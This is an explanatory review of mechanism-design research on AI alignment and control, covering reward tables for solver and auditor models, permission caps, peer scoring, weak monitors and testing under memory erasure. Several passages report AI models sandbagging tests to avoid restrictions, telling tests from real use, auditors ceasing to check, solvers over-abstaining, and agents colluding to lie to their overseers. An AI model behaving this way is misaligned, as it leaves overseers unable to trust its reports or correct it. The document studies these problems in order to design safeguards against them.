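On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming-contest problems, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it scored worse than the untrained model by the developer's scoring.

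The share of wrong programs is a poor measure by itself, because a solver can lower it by refusing to answer. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it a small reward for abstaining, it declined 97.5% of the held-out problems and was wrong on only 1%. The solver with changing rewards abstained more selectively. When it had to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, 99% of its programs failed on the problems it had previously declined, compared with 85% across the whole set.

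The run with the default table is the best evidence for the theory. As the solver improved, the auditor stopped checking, and at one point midway through training it abstained 99.7% of the time. Under that table, the auditor lost nothing by abstaining on a faulty program, but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test.

The evidence for the search itself is weaker. By the end, the controller's estimates for the eight tables ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and it had used each table 8 to 11 times. All the comparison runs kept their rewards fixed, so switching between tables may have helped regardless of how the controller chose them. A run that switched at random would test this. Each version also had only one training run. Programming suits the method unusually well because tests can show which programs are wrong, whereas on most questions the judge would make mistakes too.

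### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

Agarwal and colleagues looked for good rewards by trial and error. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, worked out what rewards and permissions can achieve in principle when the designer does not know what kind of agent it faces. (Dirk Bergemann also led the Yale study of haggling.)

An agent's type in the theory has three parts: what it wants, which actions it can take, and what it knows or will be able to observe. The agent first makes a report about its type, which can be any behaviour that the designer takes into account before deployment, such as a test score, an interview or a record of past work. The report determines the reward for each action, and a reward of minus infinity represents a ban on that action. The agent then observes something about its situation and acts.

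In ordinary mechanism design, an agent of any type can usually claim to be any other type. On a test of hard problems, though, an agent can hide its ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot pass if it is unable to solve the problems. In experiments from 2024 that Bergemann and colleagues cite, models deliberately did worse on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

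The agent acts after it reports, so the designer needs it to be both honest and obedient. An agent might pretend to be weak, receive the loose permissions meant for weak agents, and then use them for something only a strong agent can do. A good mechanism has to ensure that the agent gains nothing by lying, disobeying, or doing both.

Bergemann and colleagues proved that Myerson's version of the revelation principle, in which agents report honestly and the mechanism recommends actions, still holds when some lies are impossible. The proof turns any mechanism into one that asks agents for their types. It works because an agent can claim another type only if it can also send every message that type could have sent in the original mechanism. Any profitable lie in the new mechanism would therefore have been available, and profitable, in the original.

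They also worked out which behaviour a designer can obtain when rewards depend on the report and the action but not on the situation. Suppose a coding agent should ask a person before making a risky change and make safe changes by itself, but would rather never ask. If avoiding the question is worth 3 to the agent when the change is risky and 4 when it is safe, a reward of 3.5 for asking produces the right behaviour. If the values are 3 and 2 instead, no reward works, because it would have to be at least 3 and at most 2.

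The general test for obedience uses loops like this one, in which the agent responds to each observation in a series with the action meant for the next, and to the last with the action meant for the first. If these swaps would raise the agent's total payoff before rewards for any such loop, no rewards can make it obey, because the swaps only rearrange the rewards without changing their total. In the impossible case, the agent gains 3 by not asking about the risky change and loses 2 by asking about the safe one, a net gain of 1.

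For agents to be honest, loops of types must pass the same test. In a loop, each type pretends to be the next and then does whatever suits it best, including disobeying. The test counts only lies that a type can carry out. If no agent can pass for a more able one and no two are equally able, there are no such loops, so a designer with unlimited rewards can always prevent sandbagging by rewarding high scores enough. Agents with equal ability but different aims are harder to separate because they can imitate each other.

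### A limit on what the agent may do

A developer deciding how much access to give an agent often can't offer it a bonus and can only permit or forbid actions. Bergemann and colleagues study this case with a small example. The right action, such as how much to spend on a task, is a number equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent sees this number, but the designer does not. The designer's loss is the square of the gap between the agent's action and the right one. An agent with a bias of b wants to exceed the right number by b. Its ability is the highest action it can take.

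For example, without a cap, an agent with a bias of 0.25 and an ability of 1 overshoots by 0.25 whenever the right action is below 0.75. Above 0.75, it overshoots by less because it cannot go past 1. The expected loss is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.0208 = 0.0521, where 0.0208 is the average squared error when the right action is above 0.75.

If the designer forbids any action above 0.75, the agent still overshoots by 0.25 when the right action is below 0.5. When the right action is above 0.5, the agent always chooses 0.75, so its error runs from 0.25 too high to 0.25 too low. The expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.0208 = 0.0417. A tighter cap would prevent more overshooting but would also block more high actions that are right. The best cap is 1 − b, or the agent's ability if that is lower.

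Whether testing for ability helps depends on how bias and ability are related. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be weak, with an ability of 0.8, or strong, with an ability of 1.

| | Weak agent's bias | Strong agent's bias | Best cap for weak agent | Best cap for strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agent is less biased | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Abler agent is more biased | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

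In the first row, the strong agent has no reason to hide its ability, because a low score would lead to a tighter cap. The weak agent would prefer the looser cap but cannot pass the test. The designer therefore does as well as if it knew each agent's type.

In the second row, the strong agent would fail the test on purpose to get the cap of 0.8. The designer can prevent this only by giving high scorers at least as much freedom as low scorers. Its best option is to set the same cap for both, about 0.71, which it could have done without a test. When bias rises and then falls with ability, the best rule sets a common cap for agents of medium ability and gives more freedom to the most able.

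This result is awkward for AI companies, whose safety policies typically require stricter safeguards for models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities. A model that aims for more freedom and can reason about such a policy has an incentive to do badly on those tests. Companies also can't assume that more capable models are less biased, because capability was a poor predictor of safety in the tests of diffused responsibility.

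Uncertainty about bias also affects the best cap. If all agents are equally able and their biases are equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the average bias is still 0.25, but the best cap falls from 0.75 to 0.71 and the expected loss rises from 0.0417 to 0.0468. Research that reveals a model's aims can prevent this extra loss. Bergemann and colleagues found that better knowledge of the bias is worth more when the average bias is small, because the agent then has more freedom, which that knowledge helps preserve.

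When the average bias is large, uncertainty about the bias can slightly reduce the loss. Agents known to have a bias of 0.4 cause a loss of 0.0747, while an even mix of agents with biases of 0.3 and 0.5 causes a loss of 0.0726. The cap limits the damage from the more biased agents, while the less biased ones still use their freedom well.

### Agents that discipline one another

When there are several agents, the designer can base one agent's reward on what another reports. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, the state is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two agents privately sees a signal. Both see "high" in the good state, while in the bad state one sees "high" and the other "low". The designer wants both agents to go ahead only in the good state, but each agent always prefers to go ahead.

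An agent that sees "low" is certain the other saw "high", while an agent that sees "high" thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other also saw "high". The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores it with a formula that rewards accuracy, as in peer prediction. An agent that saw "high" expects a score of 5/9 if it reports honestly and 1/3 if it reports "low". An agent that saw "low" expects 1 if it reports honestly and 7/9 if it lies. The designer then offsets each agent's private gain from going ahead and bans every action except the one the designer wants, so both agents report honestly and obey.

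With suitable rewards, the method can produce any behaviour the agents are able to carry out, as long as agents of different types always have different beliefs about the other agents and every type can make every report. But the designer must know what each type believes, and the rewards may have to be very large. If two types' beliefs differ by one percentage point, the proof multiplies a score by 5,000 times the largest difference between what the two types stand to gain from any outcome.

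Another method, coupled rewards, makes each agent's reward depend on the other's action. Suppose two agents both see the right number, one wants to choose a number 0.2 above it and the other 0.2 below, and the designer knows only that their biases are equal and opposite. The designer subtracts 4.5 times the square of the gap between their actions from each agent's reward. In equilibrium, they choose 0.02 above and 0.02 below the right number. A larger penalty would bring both actions closer to the right number.

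The size of the remaining gap depends on the size of the biases, so the charge can correct for them without anyone having to report. When biases are opposed but unequal, the designer needs a different formula for each agent and must know exactly how one bias depends on the other. With the simple charge and biases of 0.3 and −0.1, the agents would choose numbers close to each other but 0.12 and 0.08 above the right one.

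Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak monitor that can tell how biased a strong agent is but can't work out the right action. The monitor might approve or reject the agent, limit its actions, or set its rewards. More power lets the monitor control the agent more precisely, but the monitor will use that power for its own aims. If it has a bias of 0.1 and can set any rewards, it makes the agent choose an action 0.1 too high every time.

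Suppose the strong agent has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and is otherwise unbiased. The designer should give this monitor only the power to approve or reject if p is below about 9%, the power to limit actions if p is between 9% and 12%, and the power to set rewards if p is above 12%.

A menu of rewards can remove the effect of the monitor's bias if the designer knows an upper limit on that bias. The menu leaves two extreme actions open to the strong agent. If the monitor misstates the agent's bias, the agent will sometimes take one of them, which hurts the monitor more than lying helps it. But an honest mistake has the same effect, so if the monitor's estimate is off by 0.05, the agent takes an extreme action 5% of the time. Few developers would leave such actions open to a powerful system.

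### Whether the rewards would work on real agents

Peer scoring and coupled rewards work only if the agent values the rewards and the designer loses nothing by giving them. During training, a reward is a number, so the developer can make it as large as it likes. After training, the agent no longer receives that number, and Zhou and Ackerman found that promising the agent an outcome it ranks highly may not work.

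Using the rewards in training creates another difficulty because it can change the agent's aims, which Bergemann and colleagues treat as a fixed part of its type. Permissions are less vulnerable to these problems. If software enforces a spending limit, the limit applies regardless of what the agent wants, although choosing the best limit still requires some idea of the agent's bias.

The theory also assumes that preferences stay the same between the test and the task, which is doubtful when models' choices change with the wording of the prompt. Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading their results as applying to one given prompt.

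The theory can be useful even if an agent doesn't calculate its interests. If developers repeatedly retrain or discard models they catch misbehaving, the misbehaviour that survives will tend to be the kind they miss. Agarwal and colleagues also use "incentive" in this limited sense, meaning only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

### Whether the designer would keep its word

The mechanisms so far assume that the designer sticks to the announced rule. In the example where the more capable agent is more biased, suppose the developer promises both agents the cap of 0.71. If a high score then reveals the more capable agent, the developer would do better to lower that agent's cap to 0.6. An agent that expects this will hide its ability after all.

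In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen asked what testing can achieve without such a promise. In their model, an agent is either aligned or misaligned, and the principal cannot restrict or punish it. The principal can only run tests that look exactly like the real task and erase the agent's memory between them, so the agent never knows whether it is facing a test or the real task.

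A misaligned agent that always behaves well passes every test but gains nothing from being deployed. Suppose it gains 1 from misbehaving in the real task and loses 1 from behaving well there. Deployment is then worthwhile for it only if it behaves well at most half the time. Because it cannot tell the tests from the real task, it must behave well equally often in both, so its chance of passing ten tests in a row is less than one in a thousand.

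Chen and colleagues proved that this kind of screening still works if the principal makes no commitment, as long as the agent cannot tell a test from the real task. But the principal may also want a misaligned agent to behave well once deployed. Suppose such an agent gains 3 from misbehaving, and the principal gains 2 from good behaviour and loses 1 from bad. The agent would accept deployment even if it had to behave well three-quarters of the time, which would earn the principal 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 = 1.25 on average. The principal can get this much good behaviour only by committing to a deployment rule.

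If the agent remembers its past tests, the principal can keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. This works only if the principal can commit to it. To stay uncertain, the agent must sometimes face the real task when a test was still possible, so the principal must sometimes deploy an agent that it has not tested. A principal that is free to change its mind would prefer not to deploy an untested agent.

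Keeping tests and real tasks indistinguishable may be the hardest part. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading models told records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Chen and colleagues found that screening still works, given commitment and enough tests, if the agent receives only unreliable clues about which tasks are tests.

### Agents that agree to lie

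Bergemann and colleagues show that good behaviour is an equilibrium of their mechanisms, but usually not that it is the only one, and they leave preventing collusion to later work. Their peer-scoring example also has a bad equilibrium, in which one agent always reports "high" and the other always reports "low". Neither can gain by changing alone, but the reports contain no information, and both agents hold back even in the good state.

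Agents can also score higher by agreeing to lie than by being honest. If both always report "high", each scores 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 for honest reports, and both go ahead even in the bad state. Each would have an incentive to break the agreement, since reporting "low" when the other reports "high" scores 1. But agents that meet repeatedly could keep to it, just as pricing agents keep prices high, and copies of one model might both lie without any agreement.

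The solver and auditor could also collude, with the auditor ignoring some errors and the solver making others easy to find in return. Random review by an independent judge makes this riskier for both, but does not solve the problem if the judge is another copy of the same model.

### Who may change the rules

The economics blog Knowledge Problem welcomed the theory of Bergemann, Koh and Morris as a foundation but criticised it for describing a single round of testing and deployment. A designer who has misjudged an agent needs a way to notice and correct the mistake. The blog's model for this is an electricity market in which household devices bid for power and the price changes every few minutes. If too many devices draw power at once, the price rises and demand falls. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, such a market cut peak demand by 15% to 17%.

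The comparison is less helpful for AI agents because there is no established way to measure how far an agent's aims differ from its principal's, whereas an electricity market can measure what it has to control. One reader of the post also objected that a group of agents could do irreversible damage between price updates.

Knowledge Problem also pointed out that the theory does not specify who may change the rules when circumstances change. Allowing such changes is hard to reconcile with the need for commitment. A developer that can revise its rules at any time can correct its mistakes, but its promises give an agent little reason to reveal its abilities. The developer could publish in advance which findings would lead to a change and let an outside body decide whether those findings had been made.
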